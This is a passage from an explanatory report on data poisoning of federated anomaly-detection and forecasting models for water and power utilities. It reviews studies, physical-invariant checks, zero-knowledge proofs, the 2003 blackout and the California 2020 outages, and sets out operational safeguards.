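The detector in the water study is an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses sensor readings into a few numbers and then tries to rebuild the original readings. Because it trains only on normal operation, it rebuilds normal readings well and unfamiliar ones badly. It raises an alarm when the rebuilding error passes a threshold, set so that only 0.5% of normal validation data would exceed it. If readings from an attack get into the training data as "normal," the network learns to rebuild those too, and a similar attack later may not trigger the alarm.

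Anomaly detectors can be poisoned without federated learning. In *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026) trained 11 kinds of detector on records from one water treatment testbed, adding attack readings that made up at most a tenth of the training data. Such readings might enter a real plant's archive if someone forgot to label an attack period or carelessly merged two exports. The table shows six of the detectors.

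| Detector | F-score, clean training data | Lowest F-score, contaminated data | Attack readings missed, clean data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder for sequences of readings | 0.88 | 0.44 | 20% |
| Local outlier factor | 0.88 | 0.22 | 14% |
| Autoencoder for single readings | 0.87 | 0.57 | 20% |
| One-class support vector machine | 0.81 | 0.75 | 29% |
| Principal component analysis (PCA) | 0.81 | 0.77 | 31% |
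| Isolation forest | 0.73 | 0.73 | 42% |

The local outlier factor compares each new reading with the most similar ones in its training data, so a few attack readings in that data can make a later attack look normal. PCA summarizes the whole dataset in a few broad patterns, which a few attack readings hardly change. PCA also trained in 1.5 seconds, compared with 140 seconds for the sequence autoencoder.

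The ranking on clean data therefore poorly predicted which detector would withstand poisoning. Ozbek and colleagues favor PCA and the support vector machine as a compromise, although both missed about 30% of attack readings even with clean data. They also cite earlier work in which deliberate poisoning distorted PCA detectors, so PCA may not remain stable against a more capable attacker.

Random noise in the normal records did almost no harm at the one level tested. That is mildly reassuring about noisy sensors, but it is not evidence about a sensor that drifts steadily in one direction.

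### Four test systems and ten participants

Nijsse and colleagues used four public datasets, two of them from small working plants at the Singapore University of Technology and Design. *Secure Water Treatment (SWaT)*, by the university's cybersecurity center, iTrust, describes a plant the center built under the guidance of Singapore's water agency. iTrust's *Water Distribution (WaDi)* describes a second plant, which can take treated water from the first and deliver it to model consumers. *HAI 1.0*, by Shin, Lee and colleagues, introduced the only one of the four datasets that is mainly about power generation.

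| Dataset | System | Attacks in the study |
|---|---|---|
| SWaT | Six-stage treatment plant, about 19 liters a minute | 35 |
| WADI | Distribution network with reservoirs and consumer tanks, about 38 liters a minute | 14 |
| BATADAL | Simulated city network with seven tanks and 11 pumps, one year of hourly data | 14 |
| HAI | Steam turbine, boiler and water treatment units joined by a simulator | Not used for training |

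HAI served as a control. The researchers expected their method to find little there, since a boiler and turbine don't follow the simple water balances it relies on.

The main experiment used SWaT's attack-free recording, divided by time. The first 30% was used to work out the physical rules, 15% to set the alarm threshold, and 5% as a reference set for the coordinator. The remaining half was cut into ten equal slices, one for each simulated participant. Three of the ten participants were compromised and worked together to make the detector ignore the same few attacks. Training lasted 25 rounds, and the detector was tested on the recorded attacks.

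The researchers trained 3,169 models, 3,007 of them on SWaT, 90 on WADI and 72 on BATADAL, so most of what they learned about damage comes from a single plant.

### Why the overall score did not fall

With plain averaging, the poisoned detector's F-score was 0.773, compared with 0.771 when the seven honest participants trained alone. An operator who judged the model by that score would have deployed it.

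The damage showed up in targeted recall, which is the share of one chosen set of attacks that the detector still catches:

targeted recall = readings in the chosen attacks that raise an alarm / all readings in the chosen attacks

Across all 20 repetitions, poisoning reduced average targeted recall from 19.8% to 13.3%, a drop of 6.5 percentage points, or about a third. In the 11 repetitions where targeted recall fell by at least one point, the average drop was 11.7 points. The detector was weak on the targeted attacks even before the poisoning, while it caught about 72% of readings from the other attacks.

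A made-up example shows how the F-score can miss this. It can also be written as:

F = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

TP is the number of attack readings the detector catches, FP is the number of false alarms and FN is the number of attack readings it misses. Suppose a test record has 12,000 attack readings. The detector catches 9,000 of them and raises 2,000 false alarms, so its F-score is 18,000 / 23,000, or 0.783. The chosen attacks account for 600 of the 12,000 readings. If poisoning cuts recall on those from 20% to 8%, the detector misses 72 more readings and the F-score falls to 0.779. About 110 fewer false alarms would cancel that drop, and a model that has learned to accept more kinds of readings as normal may well raise fewer false alarms.

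In the comparison by Ozbek and colleagues, by contrast, the F-score of some detectors collapsed, probably because the added readings came from every type of attack.

The researchers could measure targeted recall because they knew which attacks the compromised participants had chosen. A utility would not know, so it would have to calculate recall separately for each of its recorded attacks and simulated faults and compare the results with those of the previous model. This would reveal a drop in recall for any one of them, but not for an attack missing from the test collection.

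Recall also ignores timing. *Formally Exploring Time-Series Anomaly Detection Evaluation Metrics* (2025) gives examples in which one detector covers the earlier half of an attack, another covers the later half, and both have 50% recall. The second may come too late to help an operator who has to close a valve. A test for a plant should therefore also record the delay before the alarm.

### Rules that water has to obey

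A process invariant is a physical relation that always holds in normal operation. Engineers have long used invariants to detect attacks on running plants. Adepu and Mathur tested one in a controller at a treatment plant in *Using Process Invariants to Detect Cyber Attacks on a Water Treatment System* (2016), and even that simple experiment ran into practical difficulties. *A Systematic Framework to Generate Invariants for Anomaly Detection* (2019) showed that software could derive far more invariants from a plant's records than engineers had written by hand. Nijsse and colleagues applied invariants to training data.

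Their main rule is conservation of mass. Water that enters a tank and doesn't leave it has to raise the level:

A ΔL = Δt (Σ Q_in − Σ Q_out)

A is the tank's cross-section, ΔL is the change in level, Δt is the time between two readings, and Q_in and Q_out are the flows in and out.

For example, a tank might have a cross-section of 2 square meters and readings every 5 seconds. If the meters show 0.7 liters a second flowing in and 0.3 flowing out, the tank gains 0.4 liters a second, or 2 liters between readings, which should raise the level by 1 millimeter. If the level sensor reports a rise of 1.2 millimeters, the error is 0.2 millimeters. If it reports a fall of 1 millimeter, the error is 2 millimeters, and either the level or one of the flows must be wrong.

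The other rule links pumps and valves to flow meters. A running pump should deliver roughly its usual flow, and a stopped pump should deliver none:

error = measured flow − usual flow (if the pump is on) or − 0 (if it is off)

The rule is not applied while a pump or valve is switching, because the flow takes time to settle. In one of the attacks recorded in SWaT, a pump was listed as off while water kept flowing, because a standby pump had taken over. This breaks the rule, although each reading looks ordinary on its own.

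The check itself has four steps.

1. Find the rules. Software looks through clean records for pumps and valves whose state predicts a flow, and for tanks whose level changes follow the metered flows. It estimates the tank equation's coefficients from the data, so nobody needs the design drawings.
2. Set the tolerances. Real sensors are noisy and real water sloshes, so the errors are rarely zero. For each rule, the researchers take the error that 99.9% of clean readings stay below and multiply it by 1.5. If that error is 0.4 millimeters in the tank example, the tolerance is 0.6. A reported rise of 1.2 millimeters passes and a fall of 1 millimeter doesn't.
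3. Count the violations. A row of readings, meaning all the sensors at one moment, counts as a violation if it breaks any rule.
4. Accept or exclude. The coordinator uses a participant's update only if no more than 1% of its rows are violations. In a slice of 4,734 rows, 47 violations are acceptable and 48 are not.

The workable range around the 1% threshold is narrow. The worst honest slice had 0.51% violations, so a threshold of 0.5% would have excluded an honest participant. At 2%, nearly all the data from attackers who knew the rules would have passed. Operators of another plant would need to find their own workable range, and there might not be one.

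### How much damage the check removed

The check rejected none of the 25 honest slices (ten each from SWaT and WADI, and five from BATADAL). This is a good result, but the sample is small. Even if the true rejection rate were 11%, 25 independent slices would all pass about 5% of the time, and slices of the same recording are not really independent.

The researchers measured the benefit as the share of lost targeted recall that the check restored:

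removal = 1 − (R_honest − R_checked) / (R_honest − R_poisoned)

With plain averaging, targeted recall was 19.8% when only honest participants trained the model, 13.3% with poisoning, and 18.6% with poisoning and the physical check. The check therefore recovered 5.3 of the 6.5 percentage points lost to poisoning, or about 82%. Across five aggregation rules together, it recovered 78% of the loss, with a 95% confidence interval of 57% to 97%. The attackers in these tests knew every rule and tolerance.

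Only part of this reduction came from excluding participants. Poisoned data that satisfy the physical rules are also less harmful, and this effect alone removed 55% of the damage. On average, the check excluded 1.1 of the three compromised participants. When it excluded none, it removed between 19% and 40% of the damage, and when it excluded all three, it removed all of it.

Nijsse and colleagues tested seven aggregation rules, and the pooled 78% figure covers five of them. The check made no reliable difference with FoolsGold. Krum already rejected every poisoned update but still lost recall, because the single update it keeps each round may not be very good.

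The other water datasets add little evidence on damage. On WADI, the detector was so poor, with an F-score of about 0.26 even when every participant was honest, that poisoning never lowered its targeted recall by a full point. Unstable periods in the data may partly explain the detector's poor performance. iTrust removed them in a later release, but Nijsse and colleagues appear to have used the earlier one. On BATADAL, the check stopped cruder fabrications but excluded none of the attackers who knew the rules.

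### Metering sets the limit

A physical check can only find contradictions between quantities the plant measures. Nijsse and colleagues counted a recorded attack as covered if more than 1% of its rows broke a rule.

| Dataset | Rules found | Attacks covered | Share of attack readings covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWaT, strict search | 5 | 12 of 35 | 10% |
| SWaT, looser search | 9 | 20 of 35 | 82% |
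| WADI | 7 | 3 of 14 | 20% |
| HAI | 3 weak ones | No useful check | – |

WADI does not meter the water its consumers draw, so the software could not calculate a water balance for any tank and found only pump and valve rules. On HAI, it found three weak balances, and every batch of data passed. A municipal network in which many customers have no real-time meter is probably closer to WADI than to SWaT.

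The jump from 10% to 82% on SWaT comes mostly from one attack, which drained water between stages for ten hours. The strict search missed it, but after the researchers relaxed their criteria for accepting a rule, one of the new rules caught it. They disclose this order, but it means they chose the nine rules after seeing the attacks the rules would face. The 78% removal depends on those nine rules. With the original five, removal was 58%, and the check added nothing statistically significant to the weakening effect. A utility that sets up its rules before any attack should expect a result between the two.

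Similar rules have also missed attacks on running plants. *Assessing the Effectiveness of Attack Detection at a Hackfest* (2018) describes a live exercise at SWaT in which rules of this kind detected 10 of 18 attacks immediately. Six of the eight they missed had not disturbed the process while the researchers were watching, so the rules had no violation to detect. Nijsse and colleagues cite an audit in which such rules flagged 13 to 16 of SWaT's 36 attacks, fewer than the 20 they detected themselves.

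Water chemistry is a gap in both the rules and the detector. In the hackfest, one attack went undetected because no rule covered the water's chemical properties. Nijsse and colleagues left out SWaT's chemical sensors because their readings had drifted by up to 18 standard deviations between the normal and attack recordings. Leaving them out and fixing how the software scaled the data raised the clean detector's F-score from 0.27 to 0.756. The choice makes sense for the experiment, but a plant that did the same would need to monitor its chemical dosing separately.

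Before joining a group, operators can run the rule search on their own clean records to see which tanks and pumps the rules would cover. If it finds almost no rules, as on HAI, they will have to rely on other defenses. Similar checks seem possible for electrical grids with enough meters, since power also has to balance, but Nijsse and colleagues leave grids to future work and give no evidence of how well such checks would work.

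### A proof that keeps the records private

The coordinator cannot see the records, and a compromised participant could falsely claim that its records passed the checks. Nijsse and colleagues therefore use a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method for proving that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it.

In each round, the participant computes a 32-byte fingerprint of 1,024 rows of its training data and sends it to the coordinator, which commits the participant to those rows. The coordinator then picks 32 rows at random, and the participant produces a proof that these rows belong to the fingerprinted data and that at most one of them breaks a rule. The 806-byte proof took 12 seconds to create on an ordinary workstation and 0.29 seconds to verify. This overhead is negligible for a model that retrains weekly or monthly.

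Checking 32 rows is a coarser test than counting every violation. In a simulation, it caught 99.8% of the heavily corrupted data, but honest data failed about 1.5% of the time. With ten honest participants, the chance of excluding at least one in each round would be roughly 14%. That matters little if the coordinator suspects only participants that fail repeatedly. Halving the number of rows nearly halved the time but lowered detection to about 92% to 94%.

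More seriously, the proof shows only that a certain set of records obeys the rules, not that the participant trained on those records. Someone could submit a valid proof about honest data with an update that came from something else. Nijsse and colleagues acknowledge this and call the system a feasibility demonstration.

Closing the gap would take a proof of the training itself, which still requires a great deal of computation. A random audit would require less, since the coordinator only occasionally has a participant reveal one round's records and repeats the training to see whether it gets the same update. Utilities that can't show their records to one another might let a regulator or an auditor do this under a confidentiality agreement. Until then, the 78% applies to participants that actually train on the records they submit for checking, such as a plant where an intruder can alter the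 stored readings but not the training software.

The privacy protection lets the coordinator learn only that a proof failed, so it cannot tell the utility which pump or tank caused the problem, although the utility can repeat the check itself. The coordinator still receives the rules' coefficients, which reveal something about the plant's layout.

The physical rules test whether readings agree with one another, but they don't test where the readings came from. Nijsse and colleagues note that establishing the origin of records requires cryptographic provenance. For example, sensors or controllers could sign their readings when they record them.

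### What each defense misses

Nijsse and colleagues also tested the seven aggregation rules without the physical check, against poisoned data and against participants that trained honestly but then tampered with their updates. The table shows how many points of targeted recall five of the rules lost on SWaT in three repetitions.

| Aggregation rule | Poisoned data | Tampered updates |
|---|---|---|
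| Plain average | 6.0 to 8.6 | Up to 8.8 |
| Median | 4.2 to 6.2 | About 4 to 7 |
| Trimmed mean | 1.4 to 5.3 | About 4 to 7 |
| Krum | 9.2 | Up to 14.7 |
| FLTrust | 1.4 to 2.0 | At most 1.5 |

The physical check rejected all the poisoned data in this comparison, where the attackers had not adjusted their data to fit the rules. It accepted every participant with a tampered update, because their records were genuine. The median accepted every update that came from poisoned data, because those updates did not look unusual. A group that used only one kind of defense would still be vulnerable to the attack it misses.

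FLTrust was the exception and held up against both. It lost 1.4 to 2.0 points to poisoned data, about the same as plain averaging with the check, which lost 2.1 points (18% of 11.7). A group with a good reference set might therefore get most of the protection without any cryptography. But FLTrust's reference set in this experiment was part of the same plant's recording, so it resembled the participants' data far more closely than any reference set for a group of different utilities could.

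Unlike the median and FLTrust, the physical check could work alongside secure aggregation, because a participant can prove that its records obey the rules without revealing its update. With secure aggregation in place, the only defenses left against tampered updates would be ones such as proven limits on their size.

### Ten slices of one plant

The ten participants are all the same plant at different times. Each has 4,734 rows of data at 5-second intervals, or about six and a half hours of operation. Nijsse and colleagues describe this as a model of a utility with several sites of the same design, which is reasonable, but several results mean something different for a group of separate water companies.

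The participants had the same tanks, pumps and sensors, which is the easiest case for the median and similar filters. If these filters could not stop poisoned data here, they are unlikely to do better among plants that differ.

Using one set of rules, derived from the same recording, for all ten participants makes the physical check look easier than it would be across separate plants. Real plants have tanks of different sizes and pumps of different strengths, so each would need its own rules and its own clean records. Somebody would have to vouch for those records. If a compromised plant supplies them itself, its rules may be wrong from the start. At a plant like the Polish one, where intruders may have been present for nine months, even honest staff might not know which period was clean.

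Plants also change over time. Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) examined five existing detectors on SWaT, WADI and HAI in *Where Does Detection Fail?*. With the alarm level set so that 1% of normal training data would exceed it, four of the detectors flagged 78% to 80% of the normal readings in SWaT's later recording. The fifth, GeCo, which derives process models from normal operation, flagged 1.3%. This gives some support to the idea that physical relations outlast other patterns in the data. But Nijsse and colleagues took their honest slices from the same week as the records that set the tolerances, so it is unknown how often their check would reject honest data a year later.

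Regularly recalibrating a detector creates an opening for poisoning. Shi and colleagues tested detectors that keep updating their picture of normal operation, in 15 combinations of detector and dataset. They measured AUC, the probability that a random attack reading looks more suspicious than a random normal one. The average AUC was 0.751 with no updating, 0.759 with constant updating, and 0.809 with updating only where a simple test showed that the old picture no longer fitted. In all eight combinations where the test result was against updating, updating made detection worse. A detector that kept updating could also come to treat a long attack as normal.

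The test was applied in hindsight to complete recordings, so it might work less well for a plant that has to decide as it goes along. It also did not carry over to recordings of short batch processes, where only 5 of 17 recommended updates helped. It is sensible for a water plant to recalibrate when there is evidence of change, and to check the new records against the old rules before trusting them.

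### Partial models on a simulated grid

The work described so far concerns horizontal learning. Tucker, Hossain and Singh (2024), in *Performance Evaluation of Vertical Federated Machine Learning Against Adversarial Threats*, studied vertical learning at the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory. They used split learning to detect attacks on volt-watt control, which makes batteries and solar inverters reduce their output when the grid voltage rises too high.

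They simulated a small distribution grid, the IEEE 13-bus system, with three areas and a battery in each. A partial model in each area turned local measurements into six numbers and sent them to a control center. The center averaged the three sets and used the result to decide whether an attack was under way, in which area, and of what type. After training, the researchers interfered with these messages. The table shows the model's accuracy when they interfered with the messages from one area.

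| Task | No interference | Message missing | False message | Outdated message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detect an attack | 98.8% | 95.4% | 50.0% | 79.3% |
| Locate it | 95.8% | 87.1% | 36.3% | 69.1% |
| Identify its type | 70.6% | 50.6% | 32.9% | 46.8% |

A false message did far more harm than a missing one. When a message is missing, the center averages the other two, but a false message distorts the average. A control center should therefore discard any message it can tell is false or out of date. Authentication and timestamps would probably help it identify these messages. Physical rules would not work at the center, since the six numbers are not flows or voltages, but each area could check its own measurements against those rules before using them.

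The researchers also tried taking the largest value instead of the average. This worked better against false messages when the model had to locate or identify an attack, but it did worse when messages were missing and was less accurate without interference.

With a false message, the detection model had a precision of 50% and an F-score of 0.67, which means its recall was 100%. It was flagging everything as an attack. Recall alone would have made it look perfect, so a utility that tracks recall for each attack also needs to track false alarms.

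In these tests, Tucker and colleagues interfered only after training, which is evasion rather than poisoning. Their results suggest that poisoning a split model could be serious, because the center has only three contributions and each covers a different part of the grid. Poisoning has yet to be tested on a grid model like theirs.

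## How could a wrong forecast or a silent alarm cause physical harm?

A wrong forecast or a silent alarm rarely causes physical harm by itself. Grid operators use forecasts to decide which power stations to run and alarms to notice problems. Spare generating capacity, automatic protective devices and the operators can prevent a bad prediction from causing a blackout. An alarm failure contributed to a large blackout in 2003, and low demand estimates contributed to outages in 2020, but neither event would have happened without several unrelated failures.

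### What happens to a forecast error

A grid's wires store almost no electricity, so generation has to match demand from second to second. *Exploiting Vulnerabilities of Load Forecasting Through Adversarial Attacks* (2019) lists scheduling generators, holding reserves and planning maintenance among the decisions that depend on a demand forecast. Operators have five ways to deal with a forecast error, and they seldom have to resort to two of them.

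1. Day-ahead schedule. Large power stations can take many hours to start, so the operator settles most of the next day's schedule in advance. In many regions it does this through a market, where suppliers bid for the power they expect their customers to use. A low forecast leaves too few plants on the schedule.
2. Reserves. The operator keeps some capacity ready to produce more at short notice.
3. Real-time correction. Control software adjusts the output of running plants every few seconds. Dispatchers can also start fast plants or buy power from neighboring grids.
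4. Automatic protection. Relays measure current, voltage or frequency directly and disconnect a line or generator when the readings leave a safe range. They do not use the forecast.
5. Controlled load shedding. As a last resort, the operator orders utilities to disconnect some customers for a short time, usually in rotation, to keep the rest of the grid running.

On a system with 10,000 megawatts of demand, a forecast that is 2% too low leaves a gap of 200 megawatts. Operators keep reserves to cover gaps like this, so customers notice nothing, although the replacement power usually costs more.

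Reserves cover a gap between supply and demand in the same way whether poisoning or unexpected weather caused it. But operators set reserve levels partly from past forecast errors, and a poisoned model could make errors unlike any in the record, such as forecasts that are wrong in the same direction day after day. Operators should therefore track the direction of the errors as well as their size.

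Operators have fewer options the later they discover an error. WECC, which oversees grid reliability in western North America, notes in its *August 2020 Heatwave Event Analysis Report* (2021) that a shortfall discovered on the day it occurs leaves too little time to start slow-starting power plants or bring back equipment that is out for maintenance.

### What happens when a detector stays silent

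An anomaly detector normally puts a warning on a screen, and an operator then checks the readings, phones the site or sends a crew. If poisoning makes the detector miss something, the plant loses a warning but the equipment keeps running as before. This leads to physical harm only if a real fault or attack is under way, staff do not notice it some other way, and the plant's protective devices fail to stop it.

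Most of those devices do not depend on the detector. A relay disconnects an overloaded power line. An interlock blocks an unsafe action, such as starting a pump while its inlet valve is closed. At a water treatment plant, dosing limits cap the amount of chemical that can enter the water. Some of these limits are settings in a controller, and others are physical, such as a dosing pump too small to deliver a dangerous amount.

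A limit that exists only as a controller setting is less independent than it appears, because someone may be able to change it over the network. In the Iranian-affiliated campaign of 2026, intruders disabled alarms and automatic shutdowns at some US sites. A plant should therefore know which of its limits someone could change remotely and which would require physical work on site.

Protective devices also do little about slow deterioration. A transformer's insulation can degrade for months while its current and voltage stay within limits, so a relay won't trip until something fails. Utilities use maintenance models to catch such problems early, so missed maintenance is probably the most direct way a poisoned model could lead to broken equipment.

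### The alarm failure of 2003

On 14 August 2003, a blackout hit parts of the northeastern United States and Ontario where about 50 million people lived. Some areas of the United States had no power for four days. The official US-Canadian inquiry cited estimates that the blackout cost the United States alone between $4 billion and $10 billion.

The trouble began in the control room of FirstEnergy, a utility in northern Ohio. Shortly after 2:14 p.m., its alarm software stalled while processing an event. New events queued behind it, and the operators received no more alarms. They did not know the alarms had stopped, because the system had no signal for its own failure.

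The rest of the control system still collected accurate readings and sent them to neighboring operators. FirstEnergy's staff could have gone through the screens by hand but had no reason to think they needed to. At 2:32 p.m. a neighboring utility, American Electric Power, called about a line that had briefly disconnected, but FirstEnergy had no alarm or log entry for it. As more calls came in, its operators relied on their own outdated information and discounted what others reported.

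FirstEnergy's main server failed at 2:41 p.m. The stalled software moved to the backup server, which failed 13 minutes later. The computer staff restarted the main server, and by 3:08 p.m. its diagnostics looked normal, but the alarms were still frozen. The staff didn't ask the control room whether the alarms were working.

The grid could have survived the loss of the alarms. The inquiry found four groups of causes, and the alarm failure belonged to only one of them, the operators' poor awareness of their own system:

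- FirstEnergy had not trimmed the trees under its lines, and three high-voltage lines failed after touching them.
- It had not properly studied how vulnerable the Cleveland-Akron area was to falling voltage. It also lacked an adequate automatic system for shedding load there.
- The regional coordinator was working partly from out-of-date information, so it did not warn FirstEnergy in time.

As lines dropped out, their power shifted to other lines, and shortly after 4 p.m. the failure spread beyond Ohio. Protective systems did much of what their designers intended, including automatically shutting down reactors at three Ontario nuclear stations.

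The blackout did not involve poisoning. The alarm software compared readings with preset limits, so it had no training data to corrupt. The inquiry's security team also found no evidence that sabotage or the computer worms then circulating had contributed.

The case is still relevant to anomaly detectors because the operators took the absence of alarms to mean that all was well. A utility can easily guard against a complete stall by sending a test event through the system every few minutes and raising a separate alarm if nothing comes out. A poisoned detector would probably pass that test because it still reports most problems, so the utility would also need to check its recall for each known attack.

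### California's outages of August 2020

In mid-August 2020, during a heat wave across the western United States, CAISO, which operates most of California's grid, ordered rotating outages on two evenings, its first for system-wide reasons since 2001. The table combines figures from the *Preliminary Root Cause Analysis* (2020), which CAISO wrote with the state's utility regulator (CPUC) and energy commission (CEC), and the *Report on system and market conditions, issues and performance* (2020), by CAISO's independent market monitor.

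| | 14 August | 15 August |
|---|---|---|
| Suppliers' day-ahead bids, compared with actual peak demand | 3,386 MW too low | 3,434 MW too low |
| CAISO's own day-ahead forecast of the peak | About 1,000 MW too low | About right |
| Load that CAISO ordered utilities to cut | About 1,000 MW | About 500 MW |
| Customers affected | 492,000 | 321,000 |
| Time without power | 15 to 150 minutes | 8 to 90 minutes |

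On 14 August the suppliers bid for about 7% less power than their customers used at the peak. This made it look as if California had electricity to spare, so the day-ahead market approved more exports than the state could support.

CAISO had a safeguard against this. After the day-ahead market closes, it checks the schedule against its own demand forecast and can order more plants to run. On 14 August that forecast was only about 2% too low, much closer than the bids. But an earlier change to the market's rules, useful elsewhere, had unintentionally kept the check from showing the shortfall. CAISO found the problem after the outages and stopped applying the change to the check in early September.

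The operator therefore had a better estimate of demand than the one used in its market, but the estimate did not have the effect it should have. Any utility that plans to compare a shared model's forecast with a second one should test what happens when the two disagree.

Suppliers choose how much to bid, so the low bids were not purely a forecasting error. Old data may have contributed. UCAN, a California consumer group, argued in testimony to regulators that many suppliers received their customers' latest smart meter readings too late, which made their short-term forecasts worse. It quoted the agencies' final analysis, which recommended that the big utilities provide these readings more often.

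WECC found that day-ahead forecasts for the West as a whole were well below actual demand on both days. Some grid operators had used temperature forecasts that were two to four degrees too low, and others were off by as much as nine. One operator said that a single degree changed its demand forecast by 120 to 200 megawatts. WECC thought the pandemic had probably made weather forecasts less accurate.

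Even so, forecasts and bids were only part of the explanation:

- Four of the five hottest August days in California since 1985 fell within the heat wave. Neighboring states needed their own power, so California could import less than usual.
- The state's rules required suppliers to arrange capacity for the peak of an average year plus 15%, which was not enough for such extreme heat.
- Between 4:56 and 6:51 p.m. on 14 August, wind and solar output fell by about 5,400 megawatts while the heat kept air conditioners running.
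- Weather damage to a transmission line in the Pacific Northwest cut import capacity by about 650 megawatts, and several large gas-fired units failed suddenly.

Supply margins were so thin on 15 August that a change in wind output mattered. The federal energy regulator's *California Heat Events Inquiry Presentation* (FERC, 2020) says that CAISO canceled the load cut after 20 minutes, when wind output rose by more than 500 megawatts.

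The official accounts did not attribute the outages to tampering with a forecast. The state's regulator, CPUC (2021), announced that the final analysis had confirmed extreme weather, inadequate planning and market practices as the three main factors. CAISO's market monitor also looked for signs that power companies had manipulated the market or falsely reported plant failures to raise prices, and found none.

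An accurate warning can help prevent outages. CAISO then forecast even higher demand for 17 to 19 August, and the governor's office organized a statewide effort to reduce it. Demand was well below the forecast, and CAISO did not have to order any more outages.

### Likely harms and severe ones

Two simulation studies examined effects on grid operation, not only forecast errors, although neither used federated learning. *Exploiting Vulnerabilities of Load Forecasting Through Adversarial Attacks* altered the inputs to trained forecasting models and used the resulting forecasts to schedule a simulated power system. Costs rose, and some schedules were unworkable or required load shedding. This was evasion rather than poisoning, because the attack did not change the models.

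*Impact of Data Poisoning Attacks on Feasibility and Optimality* (2025) tested the effect of corrupting the training data of three models that learn to produce low-cost generation schedules directly, which is faster than solving the optimization problem each time. All three then produced more expensive schedules. One model's schedules broke the grid's limits considerably, which in a real grid could leave supply and demand out of balance. Another model, which prioritizes workable schedules over cheap ones, never broke the limits, but the gap between its schedules' cost and the lowest possible cost tripled.

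A literature search found no study that follows the effects of a poisoned federated model through to a simulated outage. The closest match, *PHANTOM* (2025), simulates an attack on an electric vehicle charging system that uses federated learning. The simulated attack disturbed the grid's voltage and frequency, but it isn't clear that the attack poisoned the shared model.

The table therefore separates the harms by the kind of evidence behind them.

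| Possible harm | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Higher operating costs | Simulations with models that were not federated |
| Poor battery scheduling | Inference from measured errors in poisoned federated forecasts |
| Missed maintenance | Inference, since the federated maintenance experiments did not test poisoning |
| Staff stop trusting the model | Inference from experiments in which detectors missed attacks or raised many false alarms |
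| Controlled outage | Simulation with altered forecast inputs, and the 2020 outages, which had several other causes |
| Damaged equipment or an uncontrolled blackout | Inference only, apart from the 2003 blackout, which involved no learned model |

The first four harms are more likely because they don't require protective systems to fail. For example, a household or company battery that follows a poor forecast may charge when power is expensive and be empty when its owner needs it. Its safety controls would still normally prevent overcharging, so the harm would mostly be lost money and some wear.

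Loss of trust in a model could also cause harm. If a detector raises too many false alarms, operators start to ignore it, even when it is right. A utility that drops a good model after one bad episode also loses any savings the model provided.

Controlled outages can still hurt people. Someone who depends on medical equipment at home, for instance, may soon be in danger. But a planned cut of an hour or two does far less damage than a collapse that takes days to repair.

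### Safeguards in daily operation

Saman Zonouz, a security researcher, argues in Georgia Tech's *GT Cybersecurity Expert Helping to Chart the Future of AI* (2026) that the goal should be a grid that keeps running safely when an AI system fails or is attacked, rather than an AI system that never fails. The following safeguards fit that approach because they limit the harm from a bad model even if nobody knows why it is bad.

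#### Advisory use

A utility can use a shared model only for advice and leave decisions to people or existing control systems. It helps if the model can add safeguards but not remove them. For example, a maintenance model could add a transformer to the inspection list but not remove one from the regular schedule, and a detector could raise alarms but not suppress those of the older alarm system. A poisoned model would then leave the plant about as well protected as it was without the model.

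Treating the model as advisory limits the harm from a wrong forecast or silent alarm only if staff keep using the older methods. If a utility cuts routine inspections because the model seems reliable, the model is no longer just advisory, even if the policy says it is.

#### Independent forecasts

Operators can compare a shared model's forecast with one from a different supplier, ideally based on different data. Even a forecast that repeats the value from the same hour a week earlier would reveal a large error. Agreement with a neighboring utility's forecast means little if both utilities use the same shared model, because both forecasts would contain its mistakes. Agreement between two models that rely on one weather service is similarly weak evidence, because both would inherit its errors.

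Somebody also has to set in advance how large a difference calls for action and who decides whether to act. In California the second forecast was fairly accurate, but the process for acting on it did not work.

#### Limits on automatic action

Some tasks, such as adjusting solar inverters to control voltage, happen too fast for a person to approve each step. For these, a separate controller should accept the model's commands only within a fixed range and limit how quickly they can change. The range should be based on the equipment's physical limits, not on the model's training data, which may be corrupted. Results from the poisoned scheduling models give some support for this safeguard, since the design that prioritized workable schedules avoided violations, although it still incurred extra cost.

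#### Trials alongside the old system

Before relying on a model, a utility can run it alongside the existing system without acting on its output. A trial that covers all four seasons is much more informative than one that covers only a mild spring, because forecasts tend to fail in unusual weather. The operator should keep the old system's alarms for comparison.

In federated learning, the model can change with every round, so a trial of the March version does not show how the April version will behave. A utility can freeze the version it uses and treat each replacement like any other software update, with a shorter trial of its own. This delays improvements, but the delay seems acceptable for a forecast that changes little from month to month. A trial would probably miss a backdoor, so the utility still needs limits on what the model can do.

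#### Stored earlier versions

Utilities should keep earlier models along with their training data and test results. Because intrusions can last a long time, they should keep some copies for years and store them where an intruder on the main network cannot alter them. An old model will be less accurate if demand or equipment has changed, so staff should occasionally test whether it still works well enough to use.

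#### Manual fallback

Staff need to be able to run the plant without the model. California's grid operators did this in 2020 when they called neighboring grids for emergency help, and some water systems did it after the attacks of 2026. Official guidance also recommends planning for this. The skill fades without practice, so a utility could schedule a day every few months when dispatchers prepare their own forecast or technicians do their rounds without the detector's list.

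Operators also have to know when to switch to working by hand. The 2003 operators had the readings they needed to do this but did not know that they had to. Each model should therefore have a clear signal that it has failed, someone who can turn it off without asking permission, and a way to confirm with the control room that it is working again after a repair.

### Securing the devices: DerGuard

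Models that run close to household solar panels and batteries depend on the security of those devices. An intruder who controls an inverter can falsify the readings a model learns from, and may be able to interfere with the equipment directly. DerGuard, a project led by Zonouz at Georgia Tech, addresses these risks. The "Der" stands for distributed energy resources, which are small generators and batteries spread across the grid.

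Georgia Tech says DerGuard combines security on individual devices, analysis of the whole system, and AI that finds and fixes weaknesses automatically. EEPower's *Protecting the Grid* listed it among 16 energy security projects sharing $45 million from the US Department of Energy, and described the research as early-stage.

The University of Illinois' *Securing the Grid's Edge* appears to describe the same project, with a budget of $4.2 million. A national laboratory analyzes possible attack paths, another partner studies communication protocols, and the university tests whether weaknesses can be exploited in practice.

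Fewer weak devices would mean fewer compromised participants in a federated model, which would help aggregation rules that need an honest majority. But DerGuard's stated purpose is to protect the devices, so a utility would still need to check the training data and the updates. Zonouz also warns that AI tools meant to secure the grid can give attackers new openings, and his laboratory has shown in several studies that false data can cause AI systems to make errors. A tool that changes device settings automatically therefore needs the same limits, trials and manual override as the models it helps protect.

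## Which laws, standards and official guidance apply?

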